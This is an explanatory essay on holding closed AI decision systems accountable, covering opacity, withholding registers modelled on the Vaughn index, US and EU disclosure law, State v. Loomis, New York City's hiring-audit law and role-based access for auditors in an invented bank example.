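# Accountability for AI systems whose internals cannot be disclosed

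## Why some AI models stay closed and what accountability then requires

Banks, employers and government agencies use AI models to score loan applicants, rank job candidates and choose which taxpayers to audit. Many of these models are closed to the people they affect, and often to the organisation that uses them. The developer may treat the model as a trade secret, a security agency may fear that publication would help people evade detection, or privacy law may forbid releasing the records used to build the model. People refused a loan or a job because of such a model still have a claim to an answer, as do regulators and courts. Accountability for closed AI systems therefore requires a way to answer them without opening the model to everyone who asks.

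A withheld model is a model whose owner keeps its weights, code, data or design from some of the people entitled to question it. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model processes an input. The provider is the organisation that develops or supplies the model, and the deployer is the one that uses it on people or tasks. These are often different organisations, so a deployer that sends someone a refusal letter may know little more about the model than the recipient does. Both may have only partial access, meaning access to some but not all of the model, its records and the people who built it.

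### Three sources of opacity

Opacity means that people cannot see or understand how a system reaches its outputs. Sometimes the owner hides the workings, sometimes nobody documented them, and sometimes they remain unintelligible even when fully disclosed.

Organizations hide information in several ways. *The Black Box Society* (Pasquale, 2015), a study of finance and internet companies, distinguishes real secrecy (a lock or a password), legal secrecy (a duty of silence, such as a bank employee's duty not to reveal customers' balances) and obfuscation (such as answering a request for information with 30 million pages). All three produce "remediable incomprehensibility", Pasquale's term for incomprehensibility that someone could remove, though the law may forbid them to. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) uses the term "shallow opacity" for cases such as a bank that tells a customer only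 that the system has decided, although the bank could find the reasons if it wanted to. Organizations can have good reasons for secrecy. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) mentions tax authorities and airport screeners, who might help cheats and terrorists by publishing their selection rules, and lenders, whose decisions draw on applicants' private finances.

Systems can also be poorly documented without any such motive. In *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, Herrera and Calderón (2025) imagine a national welfare agency whose software sends out rejections without reasons. An audit finds unclear wording, missing documentation and no appeal process. The agency then gives specific grounds for each denial, cites the rules and creates an appeal process. Claimants can now contest the software's decisions, even though it is as complex as before.

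An AI system can be too complex to understand even when its developer is open about it and documents it well. In machine learning, a programmer writes the learning procedure, but the rule that sorts applicants emerges from the data. Kroll and colleagues point out that a reviewer can therefore learn very little about that rule from the source code. The weights contain the rule, but even specialists may be unable to turn them into reasons. Müller argues that there is also a "deep opacity" that no expert could remove with any amount of effort. Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* (2026), concludes that when no one, including the engineers, can explain why a system refused someone a loan, that person has no meaningful way to appeal.

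That claim seems too strong. Müller observes that people who ask "why?" about a refusal want a justification somebody can stand behind, not just a causal account of the computation. A bank that cannot trace the computation can still show what data it used, how often the model errs and why it thought the model fit for lending. It can also reverse a result it cannot defend. Marwala's own remedy is similar and combines audits that regulators have the skills to conduct with clear law on who is responsible for an error.

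Real models often combine all three kinds of opacity, and providers can use complexity as an excuse for secrecy. Pasquale raises this suspicion about finance in his book, where he suggests that firms may keep their dealings obscure to confound regulators. A rough test is to ask what an expert could work out if the provider handed over everything it had. If the expert could then answer the question, secrecy was the obstacle. If the necessary records don't exist, the fault lies in the record-keeping. Complexity is the obstacle only when the expert has the necessary records and still can't answer the question.

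### The parts of accountability

Being accountable means having to explain and justify one's conduct to a body that can question it and impose consequences. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) divides accountability into responsibility, answerability and exposure to sanctions. Answerability requires that the responsible party be able and willing to give its reasons, and that someone else have the right to demand them. The paper counts moral blame and lost business as sanctions, as well as legal penalties.

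Any working arrangement also needs records, because reasons offered months after a decision are worth little without evidence of what happened at the time. Kroll and colleagues urge computer scientists to build systems that reviewers can check afterwards. If the designers never made a property checkable, an oversight body may be unable to certify it.

Answerability can be merely formal. Loi and Spielkamp describe a public servant who ranks job candidates with software without having been taught its limits. She can honestly explain why she relied on it, but her reasons are bad. The rejected candidate has no right to question the managers who pressed her to use the software or the company that designed it. Any deployer that licenses a model from an outside supplier risks the same problem.

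In *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) propose making the whole supply chain accountable. Model developers, application developers and users would each answer for their own contribution, and each would give the next assurance through documentation, certification and contracts. The paper is about language models, but a bank that buys credit scores depends on its supplier in much the same way. Percy and d'Avila Garcez also warn against making a human overseer liable for errors without giving that person any real power to intervene.

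Accountability is possible without the public seeing the evidence. Loi and Spielkamp distinguish direct accountability, in which an agency opens its system to the public, from indirect accountability, in which it opens the system to auditors. They hold that either can make the agency answerable to citizens. Someone other than the auditor can impose the penalty. An auditor bound by confidentiality can examine a model and report that it breaks a rule, a regulator can fine the company based on the report, and a newspaper can print the finding.

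This division of labour works only if the auditor can demand answers, the regulator can rely on the report without redoing the work, and the public can learn that a review took place and how it ended. These arrangements are often vague. Loi and Spielkamp reviewed 16 guideline documents on AI in the public sector and found that some described processes that amount to auditing. They concluded, however, that the debate needs more clarity about what auditors are entitled to and what an audit is for.

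### The case for full disclosure

An old answer to closed systems is to open them as far as possible. Louis Brandeis described sunlight as a disinfectant a century ago, and US freedom-of-information law similarly presumes openness. *Transparency's AI Problem*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that agencies must release records unless a narrow exemption applies, such as those for classified material, trade secrets and personal files. The essay also finds that open government falls short of its goals where agencies use algorithms.

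One argument for openness applies even where secrecy does no visible harm. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a company whose chief executive has sounder ethical and economic principles than the government that hired it, and who builds those principles into the software in place of the government's own. Citizens get better decisions than they otherwise would, but they lose control over those decisions. If accountability to the governed is an essential part of self-government, good results do not make up for that loss.

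Publishing a system's internals often informs nobody. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL security software, entered the code in 2011 and went unnoticed until 2014. According to Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, the code was public, thousands of skilled computer scientists worked with it regularly, and everyone agreed on the right outcome. People agree less about which borrowers deserve credit.

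Kroll and colleagues add that publishing a rule still leaves people wondering whether anyone applied it to them. Pasquale describes how financiers responded to disclosure rules by making transactions even more complicated, and proposes that regulators should sometimes limit the complexity itself. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) describe ten limitations of the transparency ideal and question whether seeing inside a system means knowing how it works.

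Most of these objections show only that disclosure is insufficient, not that it is harmful. Disclosure is still an effective remedy for poor documentation, and it takes little effort. The harder cases are those where publication would expose private data or let people game the system.

### Different views for different parties

In *Beyond Innovation and Competition*, Pasquale (2010) proposed "qualified transparency" for internet providers and search engines, under which key regulators would fully understand how carriers manage networks and how search engines rank sites, but the details would not be open to everyone. Comcast, then the largest US broadband company, had obscured how it managed traffic on its network. A persistent engineer and several investigative reporters needed months to get the Federal Communications Commission to investigate, and the average customer could not have detected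 the practice.

Pasquale chose as the precedent the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews US surveillance requests in secret. When monitors work in secret, the public has to take their word for what they found, and Pasquale's later book complains about the growth of "secret law" in the name of fighting terrorism.

Kroll and colleagues defend partial access by arguing that courts already work with it. US judges decide cases without hearsay or illegally obtained evidence, and the law limits the disclosure of classified information and seals juvenile records. The rules of evidence are therefore a precedent for oversight without full information. The analogy is imperfect because a judge or legislature decides what a court may not hear, whereas a provider who withholds a model may have made that decision alone.

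Kroll and colleagues most want to secure procedural regularity, which means that an authority applied the same announced rules in every case. Cryptographic proofs can demonstrate this to outsiders while the code and data stay secret. Lawmakers could mandate such tools, or require organisations that decline to use them to disclose their code and inputs, at least to courts.

Procedural regularity is a modest standard, since a lender could apply a bad rule consistently. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this and discuss further techniques for avoiding discrimination. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that technical tools alone will not prevent discrimination, because bias often comes from wider social processes rather than the code. If Kim is right, somebody has to examine what happens to applicants, whatever anyone has proved about the software.

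### LoBOX and the delegation of trust

Herrera and Calderón are more concerned with opacity that nobody can remove. Their three-stage framework, LoBOX (for "Lack of Belief: Opacity & eXplainability"), separates the "per se" opacity of complex models from accidental opacity, which comes from poor interfaces, missing documentation or institutional secrecy.

Organisations first reduce accidental opacity by testing interfaces with users, describing the model's purpose and limits in plain language, and improving data quality.

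They then limit the opacity that remains. Analysts use tools such as SHAP and LIME to estimate how much each input contributed to an output, and managers write down the conditions under which the model is safe to use. In one of the paper's scenarios, a health agency uses its triage model only for non-emergency referrals and requires a human to review unusual predictions.

In the last stage, trust depends on institutions rather than on understanding the model. Outside auditors review the model's effects, qualified staff can override it, and affected people can challenge decisions. At every stage, each audience gets an explanation suited to its role.

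Problems can send an organisation back to an earlier stage. If a model that seemed safely bounded shows new bias, the organisation returns to the bounding stage and tightens its safeguards. If people lose trust because they cannot understand or contest the model's decisions, the organisation returns to the first stage and redesigns its interfaces and documents. After a regulatory breach or a public backlash, it may have to suspend the delegation of trust and accept tighter control.

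Herrera and Calderón illustrate the last stage with a consortium of banks whose lending model cannot be reliably explained with the available tools. Similar applicants get very different explanations, and marginalised applicants fare worse for no traceable reason. The regulator responds by requiring measures that do not depend on explaining each refusal: public figures on approval gaps, a review board with power to investigate, an ombudsperson, continuing audits, and recertification before the banks update the model.

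LoBOX does not license secrecy. Herrera and Calderón class institutional secrecy as accidental, and therefore as something to reduce, so a provider who withholds weights for commercial reasons needs a justification from elsewhere. They are not wholly consistent, though. They count exposure of intellectual property among the drawbacks of full transparency, and although the model in the lending scenario is inscrutable partly because of its proprietary components, the regulator takes no measures to open them.

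A more basic worry about delegating trust is that institutions have to earn it. Herrera and Calderón accept this, noting that people in many regions of the Global South have reason to distrust formal institutions, given past inequities and weak enforcement, while the EU's AI Act presupposes fairly high trust in officials. They reply that trust should come from procedures that let people contest decisions, and that citizen juries, civic AI councils or stakeholder panels could check whether explanations are intelligible, fair and locally legitimate.

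This is a sensible direction, but a citizen jury needs evidence too, and someone must still make the hard decision of how much of the model it may see. Herrera and Calderón leave the design of such bodies to future work and present the whole framework as a conceptual proposal, "not yet fully operationalized".

### A bank, a vendor and four kinds of access

In an invented example, a bank decides 40,000 loan applications a year with a credit-scoring model licensed from a vendor that will not reveal the weights. The vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. With version 1 of the model, the bank approves 62% of applicants in group A and 59% of those in group B. After the vendor supplies version 2, the bank still approves 62% of group A but 56% of group B.

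The gap between the groups has doubled, from three percentage points to six. The bank now rejects thirty more of every thousand applicants in group B. The applicants may have changed between the two periods, so the figures do not prove that version 2 discriminates. But they give rejected applicants, the bank's staff and the regulator reason to ask why the gap grew, and the vendor has much of the information needed to answer. How far anyone can investigate depends on the kind of access they have.

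| Kind of access | What the reviewer can see | In the bank example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs only | The score for each application the reviewer submits |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as output probabilities | The estimated probability of default behind each score |
| White-box | Weights and internal activations, the intermediate values a model computes on the way to an output | The weights of both versions, and the values each computes for a given applicant |
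| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, internal test results and staff | The vendor's tests of version 2, and interviews with the engineers who changed the model |

Black-box, grey-box and white-box access reveal progressively more of the model itself. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model and can accompany any of the three, so an auditor may read the vendor's test results and question its engineers without ever seeing the weights. The bank may have only black-box access to the model it uses for lending, plus whatever documents its contract obliges the vendor to supply.

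## Deciding what may be withheld and recording the reason

The vendor in the bank example has said only that its model is proprietary. Strictly, that claim is about the weights, but the vendor may well give the same answer when a bank asks for test results or a list of inputs. A withholding register lists each item an organisation withholds, from whom, on what grounds and until when, with enough evidence for an outsider to dispute the entry. To complete one, the vendor would have to justify each refusal separately.

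### The Vaughn index

US freedom-of-information law has used such a list for half a century. In the early 1970s Robert Vaughn, a law professor, asked the Civil Service Commission for its evaluations of how federal agencies managed their staff. The Commission replied in general terms that the documents were exempt. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a federal appeals court recognised that nobody could properly contest such a reply. Vaughn could not argue about documents he had never seen, and a judge would have had to read all of them without help from an informed opponent.

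The court told the agency to itemise its refusal in what lawyers now call a Vaughn index. A typical entry identifies a document by date, author and recipient, describes its subject without revealing its content, and matches each deleted passage to an exemption and a reason. Congress later added two tests that a register for AI models could borrow. Agencies must release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt part. Since 2016, they may withhold exempt material only if they foresee actual harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law forbids its release.

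Agencies can still fill an index with stock phrases, and courts tend to defer to them on national security. Sometimes even an entry would reveal the secret, so the agency refuses to confirm or deny that a record exists. But a requester who doubts an entry can challenge it in court, where a judge may read the document in private. Entries in a vendor's register don't get this review unless a contract or statute provides for it.

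### Evidence for each ground

Vendors often cite trade secrecy, security and legal limits in a single sentence when they refuse disclosure. Each ground needs its own line in the register, because evidence for one does not support another.

An early New York State Senate bill on advanced AI models used the usual two-part definition of a trade secret: the information derives economic value from not being generally known or easily found out, and its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A vendor can support a trade secret claim by explaining what a rival could do with the information and by producing its access lists and confidentiality agreements. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a chapter from a training course on EU data protection law, gives the example of a pricing model. A competitor who replicated it would get the technical work at a fraction of the cost, and perhaps some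 of the firm's commercial strategy. The claim is much weaker for things that every lender does. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can obstruct the EU AI Act's transparency duties by claiming that basic system functions are proprietary.

A vendor making a security claim has to describe who would carry out an attack, what they could do already, and which step the disclosure would make easier. "Bad actors could misuse this" is not enough. Someone with security expertise should assess the claim, and the claim should usually lapse when the vendor fixes the weakness.

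A vendor that withholds an item on legal grounds should cite the data protection provision, contract clause or classification order, and state which part of the item it covers. Contract clauses deserve the most suspicion, because a vendor can create this ground for itself by signing a confidentiality clause with a supplier. The vendor can also ask the supplier to waive the clause, and the register should record whether it has asked. The vendor has no such power over classified material, or over personal data that the law forbids it to release.

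### Going through the model item by item

The vendor then answers the same questions for each item. What harm would disclosure do, and which audience could cause it? Would a summary, or redacting fewer lines, avoid the harm? Who decides if the other side disagrees, and when does the reason for withholding expire? The answers will differ between models, but the table gives a reasonable starting point for a credit-scoring model.

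| Item | Harm to show, and who could do it | Narrower cut to consider | When the ground ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A rival copies the model, or a fraudster searches it for weak points | Supervised inspection by an auditor | When the model has lost its commercial value and nobody could use it to attack a live one |
| Code | A rival reuses the engineering, or an attacker finds a flaw | Only the files that bear on the question | When the vendor replaces the code or repairs the flaw |
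| Training data | Anyone who gets the records learns about borrowers' finances | Sources, dates, variables and counts by group | When a contract lapses, or when the data can no longer identify anyone |
| Test results | An attacker repeats an attack that worked | Scores and error rates, without the attack itself | When the vendor has fixed the weakness |
| Thresholds | A fraudster stays just below the level that triggers a check | The factors that count, without the exact level | When the vendor changes the level |
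| Incident records | An attacker reuses the method, or readers identify the victims | A dated summary without names or technical steps | When the repair is in place and any investigation has closed |

Weights are the easiest item to justify withholding from the public, because nobody can take them back once they are released. That reason does not justify refusing an inspection in which the auditor leaves without a copy.

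The worry about gaming also applies to credit cut-offs, but only in part. A fraudster who invents an employer to reach the cut-off is gaming it, but an applicant who pays off a card to reach it is not, if people with less debt really do repay more often. The vendor should therefore ask whether people can change the input without changing the fact it is supposed to measure.

The reason for withholding information almost always depends on who would receive it. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* notes that staff of EU data protection authorities have a duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave office, so fear that rivals will copy a model is a poor reason to refuse the regulator. *Information Flow*, part of a report from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, distinguishes information that AI companies provide to others from information that others obtain by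 getting access to a system. It would make the second kind subject to valid property, privacy and security protections. Anthropic, the AI developer, told NTIA that accountability requires a willingness to share sensitive details with trusted, technically proficient partners.

Someone other than the vendor should settle disputes over the vendor's entries. Trade-secret claims can go to a regulator or a court. In a credit-scoring case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an authority or court must weigh the competing interests. Security claims need a reviewer with the right skills and, for classified material, the right clearance. If the parties have no regulator, the licence can name an independent expert.

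Each entry should also name the version of the model it covers. Otherwise, a bank could spend months arguing over documents for version 1 while using version 2 to make decisions.

### Statutes and codes that govern withholding

Two American states have written a short form of this duty into law for developers of "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A credit-scoring vendor would fall far below the computing threshold, so the bank can use these laws only as templates for drafting.

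SB 53 requires developers to publish reports on their models, and the largest developers to also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Its redaction clause, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), permits cuts necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

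This is like a Vaughn index that no judge reviews. The clause gives readers no way to challenge a redaction and doesn't require anyone to say when the reason for it will expire. The five-year rule does at least let a later investigator find out what was redacted.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a nearly identical clause. An earlier Senate version was stronger because it gave the attorney general the unredacted safety protocol on request and made developers keep it for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. The final clause has no express right of access, so the attorney general would presumably need ordinary legal process to see a redacted passage. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor negotiated amendments with lawmakers and signed them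 on 27 March 2026. Large developers who fail to publish a compliant document risk a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which may discourage careless redaction.

Another New York State Senate bill would go further by having state rules set how much access outside verifiers get and what developers may redact from published summaries. Such rules would avoid disputes over each redaction, but officials would have to write them before seeing the documents.

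Both states also exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Instead, the public gets an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. Aggregation protects victims and security details, but it also prevents readers from learning whether one developer has had the same failure twice.

The EU relies more on confidential access for officials. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how the Act sorts information about general-purpose models by audience. Narrower audiences receive sensitive material in confidence, companies that build on a model get information for that purpose, and the public gets a summary of the training content.

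The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, from July 2025, follows the same pattern. Developers who sign its safety chapter publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They may remove material that would weaken safety measures or expose sensitive commercial information. The European Commission's AI Office gets the fuller documents, and developers may redact a model report only where national security law requires it. Unlike California, the code does not require signatories to give the public a reason for each removal.

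Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires regulators and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and classified material. They may ask only for data that is "strictly necessary" to assess the risk and exercise their powers, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Under Article 74(13), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, an authority can get source code only if it gives reasons for the request, needs the code to assess whether the system conforms, and has exhausted testing and documents or found them insufficient. It seems fair that regulators must also justify themselves, though a vendor could use these conditions to drag out an investigation.

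When police, immigration or asylum authorities provide certain high-risk AI systems themselves, the technical documentation stays on their premises. Regulators can consult it immediately or obtain a copy, but only through staff with the right security clearance. Article 49(4), as the EU adopted it in 2024, also puts police, migration and border systems in a secure, non-public section of the EU's register of high-risk AI. The Commission and designated national authorities can read those entries, but a refused asylum seeker cannot. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) lists registration among the subjects of this year's amendments, so anyone relying on Article 49 should use the consolidated text.

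Under Article 113 of the EU AI Act, Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the main requirements for the Act's listed high-risk uses start only on 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act, and Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the later date covers credit scoring and law enforcement. Until then, a European bank would have to get most of its vendor's register by contract.

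### Three entries for the bank's vendor

Suppose the bank will renew its licence only if the vendor keeps a register. The vendor sends three entries about version 2, and the bank and its regulator review them.

| Field | Weights | Borrower records in the training data | Approval and error rates by group in the vendor's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept from | Bank, applicants, public | Bank, applicants, public | Bank, regulator, applicants, public |
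| Ground | Trade secret | Data protection law; contracts with two lenders | "Proprietary" |
| Evidence | Development costs, what a rival could copy, a list of the nine staff with access | The provisions and clauses, and the lenders' refusal of a waiver | None |
| Narrower cut | Supervised inspection by an auditor | Sources, dates, variables and counts by group | None |
| Who decides a dispute | The regulator | The data protection authority for personal data, the regulator for the contracts | The vendor's legal department |
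| Expiry | Review every year and when the vendor retires the model | Contracts end in 2029; personal data stays protected while it identifies anyone | "Indefinite" |
| Result | Stands | Stands for the records, not for the summary | Fails |

The entry for the test results meets almost none of the grounds for withholding. A rival could not rebuild a model from a handful of percentages. The bank already knows its own approval rates, but it lacks the vendor's evidence on whether the wider gap between the groups was visible before release. The vendor may fear embarrassment, but that is not one of the grounds.

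A good lawyer could strengthen the recorded reason by citing trade-secret law, which can protect failed experiments because a rival who reads about them avoids wasting money on the same mistakes. That might justify keeping the detailed results from the public, but not from the regulator or from a bank that has signed a confidentiality agreement and must decide whether to keep using the model. The vendor should give the results to both and publish a summary.

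### State v. Loomis

A court can accept a secrecy claim without asking any of these questions. In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. The judge had a report that rated Loomis as high risk. It came from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated the program's method of weighing factors as a trade secret.

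In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of his COMPAS score because he could not see how it was calculated. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence. It noted that he could check the inputs, which came from his own answers and his public criminal record, and that the sentencing judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But the court barred judges from using COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports containing the scores to carry warnings, including that the method is proprietary and that some studies have raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders.

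The reply about inputs addresses only half of the complaint. A defendant who confirms that the program has his age right still doesn't know how much his age counted, or whether it should have. More importantly, the majority accepted Northpointe's claim without making the company show what a rival would gain, or considering whether a defence expert might examine the weighting under a protective order. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem, and that the justices got few answers when they asked how it worked. The court had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief. Future judges can learn from the warnings that information is missing, but the warnings don't help anyone decide whether it should be withheld.

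### New York City's Local Law 144

A company can also avoid giving any reason by deciding that the disclosure rule doesn't apply to it. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results and notify candidates. These duties apply only if the tool "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

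*Null Compliance* (2024) examined whether job seekers could find the required documents. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers, mostly from those that had hired recent Cornell graduates. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers, each spending up to 30 minutes searching an employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the documents the students found and wrote to employers to ask about any the students had missed.

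| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Candidate notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both, but the researchers could not conclude that the rest were breaking the law. An employer with no report might have no such tool, might never have heard of the law, might have decided its tool was out of scope, or might have sent notices by email. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation. Of the 26 employers who replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

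The published results look selective too. The audits report impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports fell below it. Yet in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail, and that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a bad result brings no penalty under it but could help someone sue under other discrimination laws. An employer with a bad result therefore has good reason to decide that it falls outside the law. The 0.8 mark is also fairly lenient, since the invented bank's ratio fell only from 0.95 (59/62) to 0.90 (56/62) when the gap doubled, and would still pass.

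The New York State Comptroller later found that the city was not checking closely either. The Comptroller audited enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the responsible agency. The department had found one problem when it reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

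Those 32 companies had all published something, so the review could not have caught employers who wrongly judged themselves exempt and published nothing. *Null Compliance* had reported that the law gave the department no proactive investigatory powers. But according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law did allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found.

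A register that included exemptions could close much of this gap with little extra work. An employer that thought its tool fell outside the law would file the tool's name, the part of the definition it relied on, and a description of how recruiters use the output. The city could then check a sample of those entries, and an employer with no audit report would have either filed an exemption or broken the rule.

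## Giving each role the access it needs

A register entry may allow an auditor to inspect a model's weights, but someone still has to decide which auditor, on which machine and for how long. Organisations usually decide this through role-based access control, in which they grant permissions to roles such as auditor or loan officer and then assign people to those roles.

### Users, roles, permissions and sessions

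David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set out the idea in *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992). On many computers at the time, a file's owner decided who else could open it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn objected that employees of a company or agency rarely own the records they work with. Under their rules, people can act only through a role the organisation has given them, and can perform only the transactions the organisation allows for that role.

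Sandhu and colleagues made this precise in *Role-Based Access Control Models* (1996). NIST researchers and Sandhu proposed a common standard in 2001, which became a US national standard in 2004. The standard's core has users, roles, permissions and sessions. A permission is approval to perform an operation on an object, such as reading the test results for version 2. A user can hold several roles, and a role can have many users. When someone logs in, they open a session and activate some of their roles. If R(s) is the set of roles active in session s, and P(r) is the set of permissions attached to role r, the session carries only the union of P(r) over every r in R(s). Someone with two roles can therefore activate one and work without the other's permissions. When an auditor leaves, the administrator deletes one role assignment instead of searching every file for the auditor's name.

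Roles can also form a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits every permission of the roles below it. This saves work but suits oversight badly. A bank director, for example, would inherit a loan officer's access to applicants' payslips despite having no reason to read them. Sandhu and colleagues suggest private roles, whose permissions senior roles don't inherit.

Separation of duty stops one person from holding powers that should check each other. In the standard, a static rule specifies a set of roles and a number n, and nobody may be assigned n or more roles from that set. A dynamic rule lets people hold the roles but stops them from activating n or more in the same session. The 2001 proposal gives the example of a bank employee who is both a cashier and a cashier supervisor. To correct a cash drawer as supervisor, the employee must first drop the cashier role, which requires closing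 their own drawer.

### A permission table for the bank

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the access that different auditors typically have. A company's own teams get white-box access, trusted outside auditors get grey-box access, and regulators get one or the other. Researchers, civil society groups and users get black-box access. No single group sees everything, because insiders know the system's internals but outsiders often notice behaviour that never appeared in testing.

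The bank and its vendor could start from that pattern and adjust it to what the register already allows.

| Role | Weights | Probabilities | Query access | Test results | Logs | Decision reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (vendor) | Nine named staff | Yes | Yes | Full | Vendor's own | No |
| Bank risk officer | No | Yes | Test applications | Full, in confidence | Bank's own | All |
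| Loan officer | No | No | Own cases | Summary of error rates and limits | Own cases | Own cases |
| External auditor | Supervised, no copy | Yes | Test applications, up to an agreed number | Full | Sample without names | Sample without names |
| Regulator | If other evidence falls short | Yes | Yes | Full | All | All |
| Court expert | If the judge orders it | Disputed decision | Tests the judge allows | Those relevant to the case | Disputed decision | Disputed decision |
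| Applicant | No | No | No | Published summary | Own entries | Own decision |

The developer can maintain the model without knowing why the bank refused a particular person. The loan officer needs the summary of the model's limits, or she will be like Loi and Spielkamp's public servant, who relied on software that nobody had taught her to doubt. Applicants can't query the model freely because a fraudster could use the same access to learn which false statements get a loan approved.

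*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) offers a good test for such a table, which is whether developers, deployers, regulators, courts and affected people can each answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information. The applicant's row passes for "why was I refused?" but fails for "does version 2 treat group B unfairly?", because no applicant could answer that question from a single file. Applicants depend on the auditor or the regulator to answer it.

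The table covers only what people may see. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a human overseer also needs the power to intervene, the authority to use it and a procedure to follow. Permissions can cover actions as well as reading, so the bank should also name who may suspend version 2, and the risk officer is the obvious choice.

Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant in group B, who complains. Complaints go to a risk officer, but both risk officers are on leave, so a manager tries to give the loan officer that role temporarily, which would let her review her own refusal. A static rule covering the two roles, with n set at 2, blocks the assignment. A dynamic rule would not be enough, because she could log out and open the same complaint after logging back in as risk officer. A bank too small to keep the roles apart needs a rule that applies to individual records and bars people from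 reviewing their own decisions.

### When a role is not enough

That last rule and many cells in the table depend on facts about the case. "Own cases" depends on who handled the application, and "supervised" depends on where the auditor is sitting. If access is set by role alone, each combination of conditions needs its own role, so ten independent yes-or-no conditions could require 1,024 versions of the auditor role.

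NIST's 2014 guide to attribute-based access control describes the alternative, in which the system responds to each request by checking facts about the person, the item, the action and the circumstances against a policy. The two methods combine easily. The role sets the most a person could ever see, and the attributes narrow that for each request.

The bank should limit access by time for temporary engagements, so that the auditor's login stops working when the report is due. It should limit access by place for items that must not leave the building, such as the weights, and by purpose where data protection law restricts the use of applicants' records. Purpose is the hardest to enforce because a computer can check a clock or a network address but can't determine why someone opened a file. It can, however, require a case number, which a reviewer can later compare with the work the person was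 supposed to be doing.

### Regulators with a legal right of access

Inside one company, an administrator assigns people to roles. In the bank example, though, the vendor controls the weights and the bank controls the records of its decisions, so neither can give an auditor everything in the table. Either might also prefer an auditor who is easy to satisfy. It therefore matters who admits people to a role, who can refuse them and who pays.

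EU regulators have a legal right to access. Article 74(12) of the AI Act entitles market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products, to full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data. The access must be relevant and limited to what the authority needs for its task, and it can be remote, for example through an API. Access to source code is subject to the stricter conditions described earlier. For a bank's credit-scoring model, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor, which already examines the bank. Taxpayers fund most of this work, though EU product law lets member states recover the costs from a company that broke the rules.

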